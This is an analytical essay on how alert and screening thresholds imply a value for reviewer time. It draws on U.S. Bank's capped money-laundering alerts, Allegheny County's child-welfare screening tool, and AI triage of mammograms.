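The tuberculosis team in Manila based its first threshold partly on how many sputum tests the laboratory could run. U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, based its thresholds for money-laundering alerts on how many investigators it had, and in 2018 the US government penalised it for this and other failings. Both also measured what they were missing, but the bank stopped when the results were bad.

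Three legal documents describe the case, and they don't carry equal weight. The bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true as part of an agreement to defer prosecution. The department's *Complaint* (2018) opened a civil suit against the bank, so its contents are allegations. The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) gives the findings of FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering rules.

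### A fixed number of alerts

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they have reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money from crime. In 2004 U.S. Bank began using a commercial program, SearchSpace, to find such transactions. One of its tools, Security Blanket, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. Investigators looked at the highest-scoring cases and decided whether to file a report. From 2005 the bank also ran "Queries", rules that search for particular signs of suspicious activity.

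According to the Statement of Facts, the vendor recommended that Security Blanket produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than one for everything above a given level of risk. The bank followed this advice, which amounts to a fixed workload target. It then cut the number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped alerts from the six of the 22 Queries that produced the most. In June 2013 its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice), and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

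For much of this period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that suspicious activity reports were on course to be 47% higher than in 2007, and law enforcement inquiries 123% higher, while staff had grown by only 15.6%. The anti-money-laundering officer sent a similar memo in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

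A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket cap. In February 2013 staff replaced it with score thresholds. These looked risk-based, but staff had chosen them to keep producing about 500 alerts a month, in line with the old cap. The monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610.

### Testing just below the threshold

From at least 2007, the bank ran below-threshold tests on several Queries. Investigators took a sample of alerts from just under the threshold, which nobody would normally have read, and reviewed them like any others. The threshold can stay where it is if hardly any of these alerts lead to a report, but it is probably too high if many do. A small sample is enough to estimate the yield of the next batch of reviews, which the cost rule compares with the value of a missed case. The test can't show how many cases lie further below the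 threshold.

According to the memo of December 2009, staff had tested 47 items that fell less than 10% outside the threshold, and 17 of them led to a report. (The memo gives the rate as 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%.) In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests wrote that the rates over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested. The complaint repeats that range, while FinCEN gives an average of 50%.

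These rates are very high, though they aren't directly comparable with rates of confirmed cancer or tuberculosis, because a suspicious activity report is not proof of a crime. The Norwegian mammography filters left about one cancer per thousand unread exams, whereas the bank's investigators wanted to report between a third and four fifths of the cases they reviewed just below the threshold.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank didn't have enough staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The committee wrote in its minutes that most of the customers the tests had found would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who had suggested this explanation acknowledged that it came from a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had done so. U.S. Bancorp has accepted that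 the bank stopped the tests primarily because they kept finding reportable activity that it lacked the resources to deal with.

The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting their monitoring to the size of their staff. In 2008 and 2010 the bank gave the OCC documents showing monthly alert targets and some test results. But officials didn't disclose that resources determined the caps, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. In 2013 the compliance chief also removed references to the caps from a presentation for the bank's chief executive.

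### What the bank had missed

Under a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank re-examined several six-month periods of old transactions. This look-back produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports covering about $719 million, according to both the Statement of Facts and the complaint. About one in 11 alerts led to a report, a much lower yield than in the tests just below the threshold.

The look-back covered other failures as well as the alert caps, although people sometimes attribute these totals to the caps alone. For example, the bank had not monitored Western Union transfers by people who weren't its customers, and it had rated the risk of some customers badly. The complaint and the assessment divide the late reports differently.

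| Part of the look-back | Reports, per the complaint | Reports, per FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Alert caps, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | 987 |
| Queries, September 2015 to February 2016 | – | 541 |
| High-risk customers | 136 | 162 |
| Western Union transfers | 431 | 431 |
| Sum of the parts | 1,554 | 2,121 |

Only FinCEN's breakdown adds up to the agreed total. FinCEN attributes 1,528 reports, on about $318 million of activity, to the suppression of alerts. The caps alone may account for fewer, because the 541 reports come from a period after the bank had lifted its caps, and the 987, according to the complaint, include reports from Queries whose coverage the bank had expanded. But each look-back covered only six months of a practice that lasted at least five years, so the full number of missed reports must be considerably higher.

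According to the complaint, a consultant that the bank hired in 2014 estimated that the bank would have filed another 561 reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the Security Blanket cap at 1,000 a month instead of cutting it to 500. The consultant also sampled accounts below the caps and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of 68 from Queries (38%) and 21 of 97 from Security Blanket (22%).

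Another rule suppressed alerts regardless of an account's score, so lowering the threshold would not have recovered them. After a Query flagged an account, no Query could flag it again for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report. For three Queries, the consultant estimated that in 2013 this rule suppressed up to 6,000 alerts worth investigating, according to the complaint, or about 6,888, according to FinCEN.

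The Department of Justice set a penalty of $528 million, FinCEN $185 million, the OCC $75 million and the Federal Reserve $15 million. The authorities credited some payments against others, so the bank and its parent owed $613 million in all, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). That total also covers the Western Union failures and the bank's failure to report a customer who had laundered more than $2 billion from illegal payday lending. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer, Michael LaFontaine, $450,000 because subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

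### When a cap is defensible

FinCEN had already told banks that it considered staff-based caps on alerts reckless. Under the rules of the time, as the Statement of Facts describes them, a bank had to start from its risks. It should choose thresholds that suited those risks, test them, write down its reasons and then assign enough staff. U.S. Bank started from the staff and worked backwards. Regulators objected as well to its knowing what the caps missed and keeping the reason for them from the OCC. (Those rules applied between 2009 and 2014, so a bank choosing a threshold now should check the current guidance.)

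Capping alerts at a workload target is still sensible for a team of fixed size, because an alert that nobody has time to read catches nothing. The wire report, with its 57,000 customers, is an example of software producing far more alerts than people can handle. When staff proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas, which would have added 340 alerts a month, the anti-money-laundering officer replied that this wasn't practical until there were people to do the work.

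The bank had a respectable reason for cutting the Security Blanket cap. According to its internal memoranda, investigators should spend more time on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. The consultant's samples are small, but they suggest that this was the right direction, since an additional alert from a Query was more often worth investigating than an additional one from Security Blanket.

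That argument covers only how to divide up about 30 investigators, not why a bank with more than $340 billion in assets had so few, or why it also capped the busiest Queries. By early 2018 the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements, and 228 of its employees investigated alerts as part of their jobs, so the earlier limit had largely been its own choice. Because a bank pays for its investigators while much of the harm from undetected money laundering falls on other people, it will tend to set the threshold too high if left to itself.

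A cap would be easier to defend if it were temporary, the below-threshold tests kept running, and the results went to whoever decides on staffing. The bank ran such tests for about five years. Its staff used the results to ask for more people, but the bank largely ignored their requests.

### A default at 18 out of 20

A child-welfare investigation takes a caseworker's time and also burdens the family by bringing the state into its home. More than three million American children go through one each year, and agencies close most of these cases without a finding of maltreatment, according to Logic(s)'s *The Allegheny Family Screening Tool’s Overestimation of Utility and Risk*. Families describe the experience as frightening and stigmatising. Under the cost rule, this harm adds to the cost of a review and so raises the threshold.

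Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. For other calls, such as those about neglect, truancy or parents' drug use, county staff use the tool's score to help them decide whether to investigate. The investigators never see the score.

The tool uses county records to estimate the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, then converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the child records in the data used to develop the tool, so a child who scores 20 is in the top 5%. Even so, *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 paper from the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that fewer than half of the children with the highest score were later removed.

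The county has two thresholds, each combined with an age limit. The table compares the rules in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a 2019 report by the tool's developers (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues), with those in a 2024 paper by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

| Default decision | Rule in 2019 | Share of calls in 2019 | Rule in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Score 18–20, with a child aged 16 or under | 24% | Score 18–20, with a child under 16 |
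| Don't investigate | Score 1–10, all children 12 or older | 4% | Score 1–12, all children 7 or older |
| None, staff decide | All other calls | 72% | All other calls |

The upper threshold stayed at 18, while the lower one moved, which let more families avoid an investigation by default. County leaders drove such changes, with advice from frontline staff and data analyses. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the thresholds as county policy, and their definitions don't include a calculation to support the scores or ages.

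Supervisors can override the default, which is to investigate flagged calls. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the default in 61% of flagged calls from December 2016 to November 2018. A threshold of 18 therefore led to fewer investigations than flags. Some screeners told researchers that they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

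The thresholds may matter more than the scores between them. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. Even when a score was very high or very low, they seldom changed a decision to fit it. If Allegheny's screeners behave similarly, the score they see for most calls has little effect.

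### The highest score in the household

The ACLU paper's main objection to the thresholds is that scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of individual children, but each call gets the highest score of any child in the household. In the paper's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The call is about the youngest, but the oldest child's score puts the family above the threshold for an investigation.

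That is one reason the default covered 24% of calls and not 15%. Allegheny's developers set their thresholds using individual children, and the county then applied them to households. Transpara's developers avoided this problem by setting their bands using whole exams.

The household rule also labeled 33% of Black households "high risk", compared with 20% of other households. Black families scored higher on average than other families of the same size, so having more children does not fully explain the gap.

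The choice of records can also push a family over the threshold, even when it hardly affects the AUC. In 27% of Black households, someone had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of other households. When the critics retrained the model without those records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of affected families in the high-risk group dropped by more than 10%. They also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used public mental-health or addiction services. Those with such a record scored up to three points higher, enough to turn a 15 into an 18.

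A deeper problem is what counts as a real case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of harm, but the model predicts removal from home. The authorities decide on removal, and the tool can influence whether a case gets that far. If a child with a low score is harmed and nobody discovers it, the score is counted as correct.

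Vaithianathan and colleagues tried to address this with hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk call as after other calls. The link was weaker for Black children (1.23) than for others (1.60). As a control, they looked at cancer, which the score shouldn't predict, and found no clear link overall. But for children who weren't Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43), about as high as for abusive injury. The score may partly reflect which families use the hospital, so this evidence is weaker than the developers suggest.

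### How the county and the developers replied

The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published the paper, but the county had given the critics its data and the model's weights. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), the county said it knew of no concerns about its use of disability records from earlier evaluations or community feedback. It also told the Associated Press that the records helped to predict outcomes and that parents with disabilities might well need additional support. The developers referred questions about the records to the county. In another Associated Press story, on KTVZ, they said that their work was transparent and that they had published the data fields and methods for every model in full use.

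The county's best defence compares the tool with what screeners did before. Before the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk calls and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services also cites a study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that for the highest-risk calls, the gap between Black and White children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. The study used abuse calls, which the tool doesn't affect, as a comparison group to account for other changes over the same period.

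A Stanford evaluation is less conclusive. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that the racial gap in investigations shrank by 32%, but does not mark this result as statistically significant. Investigations rose by 2 percentage points overall, falling for low-risk children and rising for high-risk ones. The tool therefore redirected the county's work rather than reducing it. The evaluation also compared years before the tool with a period that included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes the changes harder to attribute to the tool.

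Both sides may be right, because the household rule can flag Black families more often than other families and still treat them more evenly than screeners did on their own. The county compares the tool with past practice, while the critics compare it with other ways of building it. Neither comparison shows how many more removals the tool would have predicted with a threshold of 17, or how many fewer families it would have flagged with a threshold of 19.

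Comparing what later happens to families who score 17 and 18 would help the county see what its default investigations achieve, because the two groups should be quite similar but only the second faces an investigation by default. To run a test like the bank's at the lower threshold, the county would have to investigate a random sample of the calls that staff would normally dismiss. That would be harder to justify than reading a few more bank alerts, because it would put more families through investigations.

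## What a chosen threshold implies about the value of reviewer time

Neither U.S. Bank nor Allegheny County put a published value on a missed case, but their thresholds imply one. The cost rule turns the value of a catch into a threshold, and it also works backwards. Suppose a team reviews every case with at least a 1 in 300 chance of being real and stops there. If reviewers spot every real case, the next catch would take more than 300 reviews, and the team has decided that this is too many. It acts as though one catch is worth at most about 300 reviews, or 1/p, where p is the probability at which it stops. (If reviewers spot only 80% of real cases, each catch takes 375 reviews at the same threshold.)

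When an institution raises a threshold, the implied exchange rate is the number of reviews it saves for each extra real case it misses. If scores come in bands, the chosen threshold gives a range for this rate instead of a single value. The tuberculosis team in Manila raised its threshold from 28 to 32, which saved 57 sputum tests for each case missed. It didn't go on to 40, which would have saved only 30 tests for each further case missed. The team therefore acted as though finding one case was worth between 30 and 57 tests.

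### The last band, not the average

The Norwegian exams that Bergan and colleagues scored show why the rate must be calculated from the last band dropped. The counts in the first three columns come from their paper, and the two ratios are calculated by dividing those counts.

| AI score | Exams | Screen-detected cancers | Exams per cancer in this band | Exams per cancer from score 1 up to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
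| 1–5 | 55,150 | 15 | 3,677 | 3,677 |
| 6–7 | 15,297 | 6 | 2,550 | 3,355 |
| 8 | 8,510 | 21 | 405 | 1,880 |
| 9 | 10,126 | 29 | 349 | 1,255 |
| 10 | 10,406 | 617 | 17 | 145 |

If a programme that already filters out scores 1 to 7 added score 8, it would miss one cancer for every 405 additional exams left unread. The average in the last column, 1,880 exams saved for each cancer missed, makes this change look four or five times better than it is because it includes the low bands, which the programme had already stopped reading.

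### 84 hours of reading, or 29 alerts

Raising the Norwegian filter from scores 1–5 to scores 1–7 saves reading 2,550 exams for each extra cancer missed. Two radiologists would have read each exam, so that is about 5,100 readings. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, reports an average of 59 seconds per reading, so these would take 84 hours, or about two weeks of full-time work for one radiologist. A programme that chose this filter deliberately would be acting as though finding one of these cancers was worth less than 84 hours of reading. If it still read exams scoring 8, it would also be acting as though finding a cancer was worth at least 810 readings, or 13 hours.

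The 84-hour estimate is rough. With only six cancers in the band, the 95% range from chance alone is about 38 to 228 hours. Low-scoring exams may also be quicker to read than average, and at 30 seconds each the estimate would halve to 42 hours.

Reading every exam also implies a trade between reviewer time and cancers found. Before the software, a programme could only read all the exams or none, and double reading found one cancer per 289 readings. The lowest score band held just 3 cancers in 20,378 exams, or one per 13,600 readings when each exam is read twice. A programme that has these scores and still reads every exam twice is choosing to spend about 220 hours on each cancer it finds in that band, though it may have good reasons.

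The same calculation works for U.S. Bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint includes the consultant's estimate that the bank lost 561 reports by capping Security Blanket alerts at 500 a month instead of 1,000. The estimate covers 33 months from April 2006, so the lower cap eliminated at most 16,500 alerts. The bank therefore avoided about 29 reviews for each report it lost, or fewer if the software would not have reached the higher cap every month.

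The bank accepted a much worse rate for its Queries. Between 30% and 80% of the alerts it tested just below those thresholds led to a report, so each lost report saved only one to three reviews. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because these alerts were the closest to the threshold, while the 29 is an average over a wide band. But both tools looked for the same kind of activity, and the same staff could review either kind of alert. Unless Query alerts took far longer to investigate, moving some reviews from Security Blanket to the Queries would have produced more reports with no new staff. Comparing implied exchange rates within one institution is the safest way to use them, because it doesn't require putting a value on a report.

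### Why the two rates can't be ranked

The Norwegian filter's 5,100 readings and the bank's 29 alerts are different units of work, so the ratio between them doesn't show that the filter treats a missed case as 175 times more important than the bank did. A reading takes about a minute, while an investigator has to examine the account behind an alert, and the complaint doesn't give the time that took.

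The harm of a miss differs as well, and it's hard to measure in either case. A cancer that the filter misses may surface before the next screen, or radiologists may find it at that screen while it's still treatable. Health Imaging's *Study questions efficacy of mammo screening* describes an older estimate that screening has to detect about 23 cancers to save one life. At that rate, 84 hours per cancer comes to about 1,900 hours per life saved, roughly a working year for one radiologist. This assumes that low-scoring cancers are as dangerous as the rest. They weren't obviously milder in the Norwegian data, where 67 of the 71 screen-detected cancers scoring below 10 were invasive. That was a higher share than among cancers scoring 10, though the low-scoring cancers were slightly smaller.

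A missed suspicious activity report may involve a serious crime or no crime at all. The bank's 2,121 late reports covered an average of about $339,000 in transactions each, but the amount of money moved doesn't measure the damage done. According to the complaint, a wilful failure to report can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, or up to $100,000 if the transaction was large enough. If every lost report had cost the bank $25,000, the lower alert cap would have saved money only if reviewing an alert cost more than about $850. But penalties are also a poor measure of harm, because regulators don't catch every failure and lawmakers set penalties to deter banks.

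Health economists offer a partial solution, which is to price both sides in money. In the cervical screening trial MAVARIC, Kitchener and colleagues concluded that manual reading of slides was worthwhile compared with machine-assisted reading if the health service would pay at least £5,000 for each additional case of CIN2+ found. The average cost per case was only £2,838, another example of an average that understates the cost of finding the last cases. The £5,000 is the price of finding an additional case, and the trial didn't measure what a case is worth. But a service that knows the price and keeps reading slides by hand acts as though a case is worth at least that much.

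Kitchener and colleagues also modelled the cost of ordinary reading per year of life saved. It fell between £20,000 and £30,000, a range in which Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence would neither accept nor reject a technology on cost alone. One could apply the same measure to the Norwegian exams scoring 6 or 7. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of a radiologist's time costs £100 and that each life saved adds ten years. At 84 hours per cancer and 23 cancers per life saved, reading those exams would cost about £19,000 per year of life saved. Because this estimate rests on only six cancers, its uncertainty range runs from £9,000 to £52,000, so reading the exams could be good or poor value.

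### Values inferred from radiologists' decisions

Researchers have used radiologists' recall decisions to estimate the value of finding a cancer. The slope of the ROC curve at any point, combined with the prevalence, gives the number of extra healthy women radiologists would have to recall to find one more cancer. If radiologists recall the right number of women, that number equals the value of finding a cancer, measured in needless recalls avoided. Abbey credits the technique to Lusted, who applied decision theory to radiology.

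Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, applied it to data from a large trial of digital mammography. Their preferred estimate was that the radiologists acted as though finding one cancer was as good as sparing 162 healthy women a recall, give or take 14%. On this estimate, they should recall any woman whose chance of cancer is above about 0.6%. Other reasonable choices, such as a different follow-up period or fitted curve, gave estimates from 66 to 227. Because 0.59% of the women in this trial had cancer, the Youden index would have weighted a miss as equal to 168 false alarms, which is close to the preferred estimate.

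In *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) used the figure to judge AI filters. Four of the five researchers worked at the FDA. In an American study they examined, a filter removed 19.3% of exams, lowering sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and raising specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. In that population, the filter avoided about 200 needless recalls for each cancer missed, slightly more than the 162 needed to break even, but the improvement could easily have been due to chance. A filter removing 30% of exams avoided only about 70 recalls per missed cancer, so it could be worthwhile only if the saved reading time made up the difference.

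Fan and colleagues leave reading time out of the measure, so their results can be combined with the exchange rate. They also analysed the Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, valuing one detected cancer at 111 recalls for European double reading. They describe the three filters as removing 30%, 50% and 70% of exams, but the cancer detection rates match the filters that removed 50%, 70% and 90% in the original study. With the labels corrected, going from 50% to 70% saves about 49,000 readings and misses 16 more cancers, or one per 3,100 readings saved. It also avoids about 615 recalls, which at 111 per cancer offset about 5.5 of the missed cancers. The saving is then about 4,700 readings per net cancer lost.

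The next step, from 70% to 90%, saves only about 880 readings per cancer on the same basis. The total loss in utility at the highest threshold is equivalent to losing about one in ten of the cancers the programme finds, though Fan and colleagues call it "relatively small".

Newer Dutch data cast doubt on the 111. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 radiologists to rate how suspicious each exam looked, on a scale from −100 to 100, during their normal work. The 40,829 ratings, combined with two years of follow-up, show how many cancers would be found if radiologists flagged slightly more or fewer women. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of exams. Flagging another 5 per 1,000 would find 0.14 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 36 extra flags. Flagging 5 fewer per 1,000 would miss 0.27 more cancers per 1,000, or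 one for every 19 flags avoided.

Read the same way as the American data, these figures suggest that Dutch radiologists treat one cancer as worth between 18 and 35 needless flags. The figure of 111 came from an older Dutch experiment with film mammograms, at a recall rate of 3.2%. At about that rate, the new curve gives one extra cancer per 33 flags. The comparison isn't exact, because the new study counts one reader's flags, while the older figure refers to recalls. But if 33 were a better estimate than 111 for Norway, the 615 avoided recalls would be worth about 18 cancers, slightly more than the 16 missed. The recalls avoided by moving from 50% to 70% would then roughly offset the missed cancers, even before counting the saved readings.

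A fivefold gap between American and Dutch radiologists more likely reflects different norms than different values placed on cancers. The Dutch programme aims for a recall rate below 2.5%, while two American studies put the ideal at 7–9% and 12–14%. If radiologists keep to a national target, we can infer little from their recall rates about how much they value finding a cancer.

The bend in the Dutch curve only shows where further recalls start to find fewer cancers, though Van der Waal and colleagues conclude from it that Dutch radiologists already work at the best point. At the American value of 162 flags per extra cancer, Dutch radiologists should flag more women, since finding another cancer would take only 36 more flags. The researchers also say that the right range for recall rates is ultimately a matter of policy.

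### What people say they would accept

One could also simply ask people. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between imaginary programmes, and researchers work out from their choices how much each feature matters. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, put such choices to 1,018 British adults, describing what would happen to 1,000 people over a lifetime of screening. The published coefficients imply that respondents minded one missed cancer about as much as 11 false positives, and one cancer death about as much as 140. (Rounding in the coefficients means that the 11 could be anything from 9 to 15.)

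The survey's figure of 11 false positives per missed cancer is low partly because it excludes deaths, which the survey listed separately. The survey described a missed cancer only as false reassurance and possible delay. If one miss in 23 leads to a death, including deaths raises the figure to about 17, still far below the American estimate of 162.

These averages describe few of the respondents. About two thirds chose screening almost regardless of its harms, and the model predicts that most of this group would still want it if it had harms and no benefits. Only about a quarter of respondents weighed the benefits against the harms. Members of the public who helped design the survey had recommended leaving the harms out. An average exchange rate from such answers is an unreliable basis for setting a threshold.

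Other surveys give very different numbers. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites a finding that women would accept 500 false positives in mammography to find one additional cancer. Early results from the University of Aberdeen's *User Preferences for the Use of AI in the National Breast Screening* suggest that false positives had little influence on women's choices, whereas shorter waits and finding more cancers mattered most. *Preferences for the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* (Woode, De Silva Perera and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong preference for fewer missed cases among 2,063 Australian women surveyed. Women who read extra information about the benefits of AI were keener on having a radiologist and software share the reading, so what researchers tell people first can change their answers.

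None of these surveys asked how many missed cancers would be acceptable to save an hour of a radiologist's time. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) came closest, with a survey of 802 Australians that included the waiting time for results. Respondents would accept software in place of one reader if results came 10 days sooner. For triage, in which no specialist looks at very low-risk exams, they wanted results 21 days sooner. Results currently take about two weeks, so no saving in reader time could speed them up by 21 days.

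The coefficients suggest that the average respondent would accept triage if the software were more accurate than another 29% of radiologists, for example 99% of them instead of 70%. But 42% of the sample strongly opposed AI in any role.

Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against women's wishes could cut participation by up to 22%, though this comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and real behaviour may differ. The Norwegian filter for scores 1 to 7 missed only 3% of screen-detected cancers. If a tenth of women with average risk stopped attending because of the filter, the programme would miss about three times as many cancers through non-attendance as through the threshold itself, and the exchange rate includes only those missed through the threshold.

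### How far to trust the inference

The exchange rate implied by a threshold may or may not reflect what anyone values, depending on how the threshold was chosen. ScreenPoint, for example, prescribes scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, so a programme that filtered out those exams might only be following the manual. GEMINI reused older thresholds because there was no time to recalibrate, and Pamova and colleagues used a formula that corresponds to no clear cost ratio. It would be unfair to say that any of these users had decided how many reviewer hours finding a cancer is worth. But keeping the default after seeing the counts in a table like the Norwegian one is a decision about that trade-off.

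Institutions often don't know how many cases their thresholds miss, so a threshold may not show how an institution weighs reviewer time against missed cases. That excuse is weaker if the institution avoided finding out. According to the complaint, the employee who ran U.S. Bank's monitoring software said a proper outside check would cost at least "tens of thousands" of dollars, and told a colleague that the colleague's own sign-off was enough until someone forced the bank to do more. The bank's decision to stop testing below the threshold is stronger evidence of its priorities than the threshold itself.

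A programme can also choose a high threshold to protect patients. Van der Waal and colleagues note that needless recalls cause anxiety, raise costs and may discourage women from coming back. A programme that filters out exams to avoid those recalls would have the same exchange rate as one that only wanted to save money. Subtracting the avoided harm first, as in the calculation with Fan and colleagues' figures, corrects for this, but the answer then depends on whether one cancer counts as much as 33 recalls or 111.

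Readers may find more cancers by spending the saved hours elsewhere. In the GEMINI study, extra reviews of exams flagged only by the software found 11 more cancers. These reviews took at most about 18 hours by the recorded times, or 54 if three people took part in every review. That is under 5 hours of reviewing for each additional cancer, compared with 84 hours for each cancer among the Norwegian exams scoring 6 or 7. The GEMINI reviews also led to 44 recalls of women without cancer, and some of the 11 cancers might never have caused harm. Even so, a programme that moved its readers from low-scoring exams to reviews like these could find far more cancers with the same staff. Anyone judging it by its exchange rate alone would wrongly conclude that it placed little value on finding cancer. This defence holds only if the hours go to other patients, and the programme should be able to show where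 they went.

The most common explanation for a high threshold is that there aren't enough reviewers. In the short run, that can be a sufficient explanation. If a hospital can't find more radiologists to hire and all its readers are busy, the threshold reflects the other work they have to do. Over several years, though, an organization chooses how many reviewers to have. The complaint alleges that U.S. Bank kept its caps largely because they let it employ fewer people, and that it paid investigators below the market rate, so experienced ones left for competitors. An employee had called basing the number of alerts on staffing levels "a risk item" as early as 2007.

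A staffing limit that the institution could lift by hiring still implies a value for reviewer time, but that value may belong to someone other than the person who set the threshold. A screening manager with ten readers may have chosen the best threshold those ten allow. In that case, whoever decides how many readers to employ also decides whether finding another cancer is worth 84 hours of reader time.

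### What to publish with a threshold

An institution that publishes only its threshold, or only its sensitivity, hides the exchange rate. The most useful addition is a count of the cases and the real cases just below the threshold, and the same for the lowest band that people still review. Together they give the range in which the institution's value for a catch must lie. A programme with the Norwegian results could put it like this:

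Two radiologists read exams scoring 8 to 10, and nobody reads the rest. Across about 99,500 exams, also reading those that score 6 or 7 would take another 500 hours and find about 6 more cancers (probably between 2 and 13). Not reading those that score 8 would save 280 hours but miss about 21 more cancers.

Anyone, including women deciding whether to attend, can read that and disagree with it. The programme should add how many needless recalls the threshold avoids, and whether its figures come from current exams or old ones. It should also name who chose the threshold and why, even if the reason is that the vendor supplied it or that no more readers were available. If staffing is the reason, the programme should say what one more reader would find. Finally, it should report what the readers did with the hours saved.

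Banks can't be quite so open, because money launderers would learn how to stay below the threshold, but they can give the same figures to a regulator. In its suit against U.S. Bank, the government asked the court to order the bank to meet with FinCEN every year for two years, list its independent tests, and explain why its resources were sufficient.
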